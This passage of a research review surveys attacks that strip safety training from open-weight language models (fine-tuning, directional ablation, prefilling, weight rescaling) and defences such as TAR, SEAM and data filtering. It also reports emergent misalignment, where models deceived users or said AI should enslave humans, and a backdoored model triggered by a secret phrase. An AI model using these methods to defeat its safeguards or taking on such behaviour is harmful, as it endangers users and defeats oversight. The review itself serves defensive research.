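Researchers have rarely tested whether honesty survives these attacks. Yang and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, fell as they increased the number of harmful training examples. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar drop after directional ablation. A lower score may only mean that the attack damaged the model's knowledge, so it isn't evidence of deception.

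The evidence about character is even thinner. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the research consortium in the NPR report, said some ablated models had a "bubbly persona" and praised a user's plan to build a bomb as a great idea. In the report on the company that sells access to altered models, a critic compared such models to sociopaths. These are impressions, and no one has backed them by measuring a model's character before and after the edit.

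Hunter's description fits the finding that an ablated model still behaves like an assistant. If its training to be friendly and encouraging survives, that friendliness makes the model more dangerous, because it now encourages plans it would once have rejected. He worries particularly about isolated users, who may have nobody else to discourage them.

The persona training by Maiya and colleagues is a more direct test. It shows that someone who can train the weights can replace a model's character, but not what happens to the original character when an attacker only wants to remove the refusals.

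### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour far beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to programming. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. The effect also appeared in an open-weight model, though less strongly.

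The researchers ran control experiments in which the examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore did not cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant appearing to harm an unsuspecting user.

As another control, the team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests. It complied with far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, yet was more likely to deceive users in a test with factual questions. Removing a model's refusals therefore doesn't necessarily make it malicious, and a model that still refuses harmful requests may have become dishonest.

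Later studies made the effect easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. They found broad misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and could produce it with a single rank-1 LoRA add-on. The altered models also gave coherent answers more often than those in the original study, so general damage to their abilities is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

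In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. They found activation patterns that correspond to personas, including a toxic one that strongly predicted the misaligned behaviour. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

That quick recovery suggests that narrow training had strengthened one disposition and suppressed another without deleting the original values. Saying the values were "replaced" could therefore be misleading, because the behaviour had changed but the weights probably still held most of what the model needed to behave well. Someone who wants an honest model could use what remains to repair a damaged copy, but an attacker has no reason to do so.

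These results matter most when an intruder alters a model that someone else relies on. An owner who removes refusals knows that the model has changed, but an intruder's victim may test only whether it still refuses. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 how such a test can fail, by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase appeared. With the phrase, 63.3% of its answers received the worst harm rating, compared with 4.2% without it and 1.8% for the original model.

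## Can a model be trained to resist tampering?

Developers designed ordinary safety training to withstand attacks through prompts, not changes to the model's weights. Its failure when attackers change the weights leaves open whether another kind of training could resist them. Researchers have proposed many methods, mostly to protect refusals or to prevent access to dangerous knowledge. The main studies did not test whether a model's honesty or character would survive tampering.

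An attacker wants a model that is still capable and answers harmful requests, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted 15 defences into two strategies. Anchoring tries to make harmful fine-tuning fail, so that the model keeps refusing. Self-destruction lets the fine-tuning proceed but tries to make it leave the model useless.

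### TAR: training against simulated attacks

The best-known anchoring method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to Llama 3 8B Instruct. TAR starts with a model that already has some safeguard. In each round, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 64 updates, and measures how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next copy will come out of the same treatment less harmful. The loss to minimise is

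$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over several attacks. The two $\lambda$s set how much each part counts.

The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy misbehaves. To protect refusals, the team used a preference loss, which falls as the attacked copy assigns more probability to a refusal and less to a harmful answer.

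To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, the team maximised the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which is highest when the copy considers every next token equally likely. The simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the attack. The team had less success with the more obvious approach of maximising the attacker's own loss, which produced a model whose loss was very high for the first few updates of an attack and then dropped quickly.

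The second part of the loss keeps the model useful by penalising damage:

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}} = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

For a harmless text $x$, $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss. The other term measures how far the model's activations $h_\theta(x)$ have moved from their values before this training began.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would require tracing the effect through all 64 updates. TAR approximates this effect by writing the attacked weights as $\theta + \delta$ and treating the displacement $\delta$ as fixed, so the gradient measured at the attacked copy can be applied directly to the original weights.

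Tamirisa and colleagues report their best results for dangerous knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. Models with the other defences recovered to between 61.3% and 66.0%. Results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar. The paper claims resistance to hundreds of updates, and it acknowledges that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and some learning rates it had not met in training. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.)

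The results for refusals were much weaker. Even in its developers' own tests, the TAR model answered an average of 63.9% of harmful requests after five attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

It also made the model less capable. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subject fell by 12.6 percentage points in the biosecurity experiment, 11.7 in chemistry and 7.5 in cybersecurity. As a share of the original accuracy, each of these losses exceeds TamperBench's 10% limit. The refusal version's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

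### SEAM: making harmful training ruin the model

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took the other approach with a method called SEAM. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, so they tried to arrange the weights so that the gradient towards harmful answers leads away from general ability. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ul}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{up}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{sd}}$$

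The self-destructive term $L_{\mathrm{sd}}$ is the cosine similarity between two gradients:

$$L_{\mathrm{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

where $g_a$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ is the gradient of the loss on useful ones. Minimising it turns the two gradients in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$, which changes the loss on useful tasks by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the useful loss rises.

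Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient of its harmful loss is $g_b = (1, 0)$, and the gradient of its useful loss is $g_a = (-0.6, 0.8)$. A step of size 0.1 towards harmful answers lowers the harmful loss by 0.1 but raises the useful loss by 0.06. An attacker who repeats this step many times makes the model more compliant but less competent.

The unlearning term $L_{\mathrm{ul}}$ is the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so minimising it makes those answers less probable. The attacker then needs more steps to restore them, and each step damages the model further. The utility term $L_{\mathrm{up}}$ is the loss on refusals of the same harmful requests. Despite its name, it contains no useful tasks, but it stops the unlearning term from destroying the model's general ability. When the researchers left it out, the model did little better than guessing on ordinary test questions.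 When they left out $L_{\mathrm{sd}}$ instead, attacks no longer reduced the model's ability, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the self-destruction.

Training on $L_{\mathrm{sd}}$ requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights change. An exact answer involves a number for every pair of weights, or about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights. SEAM avoids this by measuring a gradient $g$ twice, the second time after moving the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a chosen direction $v$. If $H$ is the full table of numbers, then

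$$Hv \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

which is all the calculation needs.

SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks about as well as before. Under the most aggressive harmful fine-tuning, the average fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Milder attacks left the model competent and safe. When one-fifth of the attacker's examples were harmful, the harmfulness score reached 76.6% for the undefended model and 9.5% for the SEAM model.

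Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its average ability stayed above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions. In a separate experiment, they trained SEAM on half the categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the other half. One attack, the gentlest, met both conditions, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and ability of 49.7%. That harmfulness score is still much better than the undefended model's 27.1%, and it is close enough to 10% that a slightly higher harmfulness threshold would have changed the verdict.

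The paper reports that SEAM withstood a few attempts to work around it, including one that also trained the model on harmless tasks. It leaves for future research whether SEAM works on very large models and whether it can withstand attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

Self-destruction is also a limited deterrent, because an attacker who ruins a copy can start again from the original file.

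### Four models of the attacker

TAR and SEAM each assume something about what the attacker will do. Zloczower and colleagues found that all 15 defences make such an assumption, and that their loss functions follow four templates. Each template adds a term to an ordinary alignment loss $L_{\mathrm{align}}$, which rewards refusing harmful requests and performing well on harmless ones.

| Template | Loss | Defences |
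|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | $\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$ | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, AntiDote, LoX |
| Removal of harmful information | $L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\mathrm{purge}}(\theta)$ | RepNoise, KT-IPA (in part) |
| Look-ahead | $L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$ | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA (in part) |
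| Coupling trap | $L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta) + L_{\mathrm{couple}}(\theta)$ | SEAM, SDD |

In a **robust basin** defence, the developer looks for weights that stay safe under the worst small change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$, while a capability loss $L_c$ keeps the model useful. Vaccine applies the changes to the model's activations, and T-Vaccine does so only in selected layers. VAA changes the weights and emphasizes the safety examples that the model handles worst. SAM-unlearning also changes the weights, while training the model to forget something. AntiDote trains against LoRA add-ons that another network generates, so it could also count as a look-ahead defence, and the paper's text discusses it as one. LoX needs no additional training. It moves the weights further along the main directions in which safety training moved them.

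**Removal of harmful information.** These methods raise the loss on harmful answers, $L_h$, and add a term, $R_{\mathrm{purge}}$, that scrambles the activations that produce those answers. RepNoise pushes the activations towards random noise, so that they contain little information an attacker could recover by gradient descent.

In **look-ahead** training, the developer simulates an attack, which produces weights $\theta'$, and penalises undesirable properties of those weights. TAR and its predecessor MLAC simulate many updates, while Booster simulates only one and penalises any fall in the loss on harmful data. CTRAP uses the same approach to make the model self-destruct. It simulates one harmful update and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

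A **coupling trap** makes a model lose ability as an attacker trains it toward harmful behavior. The developer creates this link without simulating an attack. SEAM does so through the gradients, and SDD through training examples that pair harmful requests with fluent but unrelated answers. An attacker who tries to undo SDD's pairing is supposed to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

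In every template, the developer defends against a limited set of attacks, defined by a maximum size of change, the model's current activations, the length of a simulated attack, or gradients measured near the released weights. After release, a real attacker can go beyond those limits. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that the protection would wear off as an attacker kept training.

### Changing the seed and the training details

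The first serious challenge came from Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), who re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated attacks with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples. They also varied the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format and data. According to Zloczower and colleagues, these changes overturned conclusions from the original evaluations. None of the changes requires longer training or any insight into how the defence works, and an attacker might make several by accident.

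*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, also reports this problem. An appendix describes the method as very sensitive to its settings. At the same learning rate, the defence survived three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after one pass with another. The paper explains that it does not average its main results over seeds because of this sensitivity.

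A later comparison shows how misleading a single seed can be. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested RepNoise against a newer defence, BECON. In a long attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores with three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. RepNoise looked clearly better with the first seed, but its average was worse, at 32.3 compared with 25.6. In a second attack, the averages were nearly equal, but RepNoise's scores again ranged widely, from 9.6 to 46.2.

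This kind of variation helps an attacker. A defence that holds with half of all seeds may stop a single attempt, but a persistent attacker can keep changing the seed until the attack succeeds.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if a defence works as intended and the attacker continues the attack. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They attacked each defended model at three learning rates, making 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. In every attack, they trained a LoRA add-on on harmful examples for three passes through the data, or 3,375 updates. They measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points during each attack.

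StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the model's harmfulness by rating from 0 to 1 how useful its answers were for harmful requests. In all 72 runs, the score was higher at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372, and individual rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

Harmfulness rose in every run, but a rise of 0.022 could leave a defence practically intact, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences had made almost no difference. In most runs, the defences also did little to delay the rise, which came during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

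Some attacks also made the model more accurate. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness score of Llama 2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while the model's accuracy on a set of general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

Other attacks reduced the model's accuracy. Harmfulness in the CTRAP version of Zephyr 7B rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a real loss but far from the collapse that CTRAP aims for. VAA protected Qwen3 8B better. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, by which point accuracy had fallen from 45.5% to 25.5%, leaving the attacker with a poor model.

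The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, VAA reduced the model's accuracy by about a third before any attack, from 66.4% to 42.5%, and it did not keep harmfulness low on the other three models.

The experiment has gaps. Each run used one seed, one attack dataset and LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. The researchers adapted SAM-unlearning from a different task, and they tuned four defences partly on the same ability questions they later used to judge them. They did not test TAR, SEAM or any method that removes harmful information. Their result for SDD gives some reason to doubt coupling traps in general, but it doesn't show that SEAM would fail the same way.

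### Removing refusals without further training

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. A SEAM model is supposed to break when someone updates its weights along the gradient towards harmful answers. Directional ablation doesn't follow that gradient, so it may never trigger the breakdown. TAR trains only against simulated fine-tuning attacks, so there is no particular reason to expect that training to make a model resist ablation.

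The team trained its own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured attack success on three sets of harmful requests. For each request, they tried 96 ablated versions of the model, one for each combination of its 32 layers and three edit strengths, and counted a success if any version gave a harmful answer. Ablation succeeded on 73 to 96% of requests for SEAM, 26 to 62% for TAR, and 85 to 97% for the model without either defence.

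Taking the best of 96 attempts raises these figures a great deal. If each edited version answered a given request with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ versions answered would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $N = 96$, this is 98%. Mistakes by the automatic grader add up in the same way. If it wrongly marked 1% of answers as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, 62% of requests would count as successes even if the model never complied. Real attempts and mistakes are not independent, so the inflation is smaller, but the measure still favours the attacker.

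Kuo and colleagues also report results for smaller budgets. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Defence | Requests | No edit | One random edit | One edit chosen in advance | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SEAM | 14 categories of harm | 2 | 4 | 58 | 73 |
| SEAM | AdvBench | 0 | 4 | 84 | 96 |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 1 | 5 | 8 | 93 |
| TAR | 14 categories of harm | 5 | 5 | 6 | 26 |
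| TAR | AdvBench | 4 | 13 | 30 | 62 or 68 |
| TAR | HarmBench | 29 | 30 | 40 | 33 or 77 |

The column for a single edit chosen in advance is the most realistic for an altered model that someone shares online. The attacker tries all the edits on some practice requests, keeps the best one, and uses it for every later request. This defeated SEAM on two of the three sets. On the third, the success rate was only 8%, but it rose to 90% with five edits to choose from. An attacker could store five versions of a small model without much trouble.

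The evidence against TAR is less clear. One edit had almost no effect on the first set of requests. On HarmBench, the model already complied with 29% of requests before any edit, and the paper puts the rate after the full attack at 33% in one place and 77% in another.

TAR's lower scores may also partly reflect a weaker model. In this experiment, TAR reduced accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, and SEAM reduced it to 63.0%. Both losses are larger than the defences' own developers reported, although some of the models and training data differed. Ablation did little further damage. After a single edit, accuracy fell to 61.5% with SEAM and rose to 48.4% with TAR.

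The researchers also tried prefilling, which means supplying the first words of a compliant answer. It had only a modest effect on the 8B models but worked better on some smaller ones. Combining it with ablation raised attack success on the 3B version of SEAM from 41% to 80%. This would make sense if these defences are as shallow as ordinary safety training.

### Training against ablation

If a defence fails because its simulated attacker never tries ablation, the developer can add ablation to the simulation. Kuo and colleagues call this abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART computes a refusal direction for each layer and removes it from that layer. It then picks the layer where this most reduces the loss on harmful answers, which gives edited weights $\tilde{\theta}$. The loss is

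$$L = -\gamma_1 \log\big(\ell(\tilde{\theta}; y^-) + \varepsilon\big) + \gamma_2\, \ell(\theta; y^+)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss, $y^-$ a harmful answer and $y^+$ a refusal. The first term makes harmful answers improbable after the edit, and the second keeps the unedited model refusing. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite, and the $\gamma$s balance the terms. As in TAR, the method takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

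The reduction in attack success is 10 to 20% in the paper's summary, but individual results vary more. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

The team tested defenses against ablation and harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which succeeded 77% of the time with or without it. TAR and ART together did best overall, cutting the success rate of fine-tuning to 43%, but ablation still succeeded 67% of the time.

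The measurements are also unstable. Ablation succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in this comparison, but only 26% of the time in the earlier test on requests from the same collection. The team used different automatic graders for the two tests, which may explain some of the gap.

ART has the same limitation as the defences it supplements. During training, it uses only one method to find a refusal direction and removes that direction from one layer at a time. Wollschläger and colleagues used a search to find many workable directions, and nobody has shown that ART protects against attacks that use them.

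### Stronger simulated attackers

Another response is to keep the look-ahead approach but simulate a more serious attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier defences failed because their simulated attacks were too short. Longer ones are expensive if the developer has to run a new attack for every update. The paper's method, PATCHER, therefore runs one attack of 300 updates, records the total displacement of the weights, $\delta$, and reuses it for up to 1,000 defensive updates before simulating another. Its loss is

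$$L = \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta)$$

so the model has to give safe answers both with the recorded attack added to its weights and without it. Training takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training, or about one and a half times as long if the attacks run in parallel on additional processors.

The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights and full fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and maths problems. On three sets of requests, the attack succeeded 18.2%, 18.1% and 26.5% of the time, compared with 56.0%, 38.8% and 58.6% for ordinary safety training. The reductions of 53 to 68% that the paper reports are relative. The advantage shrank when the attacker used unfamiliar data. With one other collection of harmful examples, the attack succeeded on AdvBench 71.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for ordinary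 safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples.

Training against longer simulated attacks protected the model better. Training against attacks of 50 updates gave little protection. Results improved quickly as the attacks lengthened to 300 updates, with smaller gains beyond that.

The paper's theory suggests why this can't continue indefinitely. It compares the gradient that the developer uses with the one that would best prepare the model for the real attack, and shows that the relative error $\sigma$ satisfies

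$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big(M_- T_{\mathrm{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\mathrm{test}} - T_{\mathrm{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

where $T_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the number of updates in the simulated attack, $T_{\mathrm{test}}$ the number in the real one, $\eta$ the learning rate, and the other letters constants that depend on the shape of the losses. Raising $T_{\mathrm{train}}$ shrinks the second term. But the developer has to choose $T_{\mathrm{train}}$ before release, and the attacker chooses $T_{\mathrm{test}}$ afterwards. The first term also grows with $T_{\mathrm{test}}$ even if the two numbers match. This is only an upper limit on the error and applies only for small learning rates, so it doesn't prove that longer attacks must succeed, but it agrees with what Zloczower and colleagues observed.

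In the same tests, the TAR-trained model complied with 79.6 to 93.5% of requests after the attack, far more than the model with ordinary safety training. But in the comparison by Kuo and colleagues, TAR had resisted fine-tuning better than any other single defence. The two teams used different models, data and settings, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. A developer who followed TAR's published method could not be confident of getting the protection reported for it.

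### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

A defence can be worth having even if it can be broken. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with limited computing power. Wang and colleagues describe SEAM as a deterrent that makes attackers choose between a model that isn't harmful enough and one that isn't capable enough. On this view, a defence succeeds if removing the trained values takes enough resources that some attackers give up.

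Tampering is hard to deter because removing a model's trained values is so cheap. *Badllama 3* put the cost for an 8B model at under $0.50. A defence that multiplied this by 1,000 would still leave it under $500, which would put off a curious owner but hardly an organised group. Most measured defences achieve far less. In the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, defended models usually became harmful after about as much training as undefended ones. Only one person has to pay for the removal, because they can then share the altered model with others.

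Added resistance is more useful when something else limits the attacker. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can cap the number of updates, so a defence that survives a short attack may be enough. The developers of several of these methods had such services in mind. Resistance could also help owners who would otherwise accidentally weaken a model's refusals while training it on harmless data, because they won't raise the learning rate or try another seed to get around the defence.

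### What a fair test needs

Most disagreements between these studies come from differences in how the researchers ran the attacks. Zloczower and colleagues recommend continuing an attack and plotting harmfulness throughout, instead of reporting it at one stopping point. They cite an established check from research on adversarial attacks: double the attacker's effort, and if success still rises, the test ended too early. Running the same attack on an undefended model shows how much the defence contributed to the final result.

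A test of tamper resistance should run each attack with several random seeds. For an open-weight model, the worst result matters more than the average, because the attacker can choose which run to keep. The test should also vary the data, learning rate and training software, and include both LoRA and full fine-tuning. TamperBench automates part of this by searching over 40 settings for each attack. Ablation and prefilling should be included too, since they take less compute than fine-tuning and an attacker is likely to try them first. The test also needs an attack designed around the particular defence, because the most capable attackers would use one, but this is the hardest part to standardise.

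Researchers need to measure a model's ability before the attack, to see how much the defence reduced it, and again afterwards, to see how much the attacker has left. VAA looks excellent on Zephyr until one accounts for the ability lost to the defence, and an attack on a self-destructing model can look successful unless one checks what the model can still do. The test questions should differ from those used to tune the defence. If a test counts the best of many attempts, researchers should also report the success of a single edited model. People should check a sample of the automatic grades.

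For self-destructing models, the test should also include an attempt at repair, because an attacker could damage the model while removing its refusals and then restore its abilities by training it on harmless data. Wang and colleagues tried to restore a ruined SEAM model and report that it was extremely hard, but other teams have not yet confirmed this.

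## Does leaving knowledge out last longer, and can resistance be proved?

A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the recipe, in which case anyone who removes the refusal can get it. A developer could instead try to keep that knowledge out of the model. An attacker who removed the refusal would then get vague or wrong answers, and would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

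There are two main ways to keep knowledge out of a model. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose the knowledge. Data filtering leaves the material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

### Unlearning

Some unlearning methods make text about the unwanted subject less probable while training the model to behave as before on everything else. Others change the model's activations. Representation rerouting, for example, trains the model until text about the subject produces activations at right angles to the original ones.

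Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They tested the result with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25%. To judge each method, they calculated

$$S = \frac{(K - K') - (U - U')}{K - 0.25}$$

where $K$ and $K'$ are the model's accuracy on the biology questions before and after unlearning, and $U$ and $U'$ are its general ability before and after. A perfect method would score 1. Representation rerouting did best. It lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, which gives $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$.

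The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back with specially designed prompts and by tampering. The table shows the percentage of biology questions answered correctly, and each unlearned model's score on a conversation test before any attack.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
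| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |
| Random misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 updates and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. So few examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had mainly stopped the model from using it. TAR resisted the attacks much better, but the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.

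Prompt attacks recovered far less than tampering did. A developer who tested the rerouted model only with prompts would have seen accuracy rise from 26% to 28% and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

A later comparison shows that the attacker's learning rate can mislead a tester about how well a defence works. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked nine defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at five learning rates and counted the updates needed to reach 60% accuracy. At the lowest rate, seven of the nine were still below 60% after 510 updates. At the highest rate, all nine passed 60% after an average of 20 to 66 updates, depending on the defence. TAR scored 30.7% after 510 updates at the lowest rate, but reached 61.8% after about 66 at the highest.

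### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns harmful material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on all of the text, and others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

Their filter works in two stages. The first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass through. The rest go to a small classifier, which the team trained to distinguish threatening material from ordinary biology. The strongest version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document that fails the first stage, about 8% of the main training data. The team preferred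 to err toward removing too much.

Measuring what a model doesn't know was harder than expected, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard biology test. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test that scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than guessing on that version.

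The team attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for up to 10,000 updates. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted it, and estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with earlier defences. Further training on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid representation rerouting.

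The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the team found no loss of ability outside biology. But a developer has to choose what to filter before training begins, and can't correct a mistake without training again. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one model of this size takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The strong filter also discards a good deal of legitimate science, which may affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

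The attack took little computing by comparison, about 17 hours per run on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can manage 100 updates can probably manage thousands. They expect the shortage of good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The biology dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect, though only one attacker has to collect it.

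The figure of 10,000 updates also depends on the attack. In Rosati and colleagues' February comparison, a filtered model reached 60% accuracy after about 126 updates at the highest learning rate. It still took more updates than any of the nine defended Llama models at that rate.

### Supplying what the model lacks

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked filtered models to answer them with and without the relevant abstract. The models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. An attacker could therefore connect a filtered model to a search engine or a collection of papers instead of training it.

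How much this helps depends on what the attacker could do alone. The researchers point out that someone who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model may add little. The test included only questions whose answers were obvious from the abstract, so it doesn't show how well a filtered model could combine many documents into a plan.

Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, so the two defences complement each other. But rerouting changes a finished model, and fine-tuning can undo that change. None of the defended models withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

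The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain errors and mixed the altered papers into the last stage of training. This didn't clearly improve resistance, and further training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

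### Rescaling the weights

Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at different speeds. Consider a model that has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and predicts their product. An attacker wants it to predict 1 and trains it with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

With a step size of 0.1, one update gives

$$a' = a + 0.1\,(1 - ab)\,b, \qquad b' = b + 0.1\,(1 - ab)\,a$$

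Suppose one copy has weights $(a, b) = (0.1, 0.1)$ and another has $(1, 0.01)$. Both predict 0.01. After one update, the first copy's weights are both 0.1099 and it predicts about 0.012. The second copy's weights are about 1.001 and 0.109, and it predicts about 0.109. Its prediction moves nearly 50 times as far because how much each weight changes depends on the other weight. An attacker who receives the first copy can turn it into the second without any training by multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10.

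Large language models allow the same trick. In the step that passes information between tokens, the model multiplies one token's vector $x$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and another's vector $y$ by a key matrix $W_K$. The amount of information that passes depends on

$$(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = (\alpha W_Q x)\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} W_K y\right)$$

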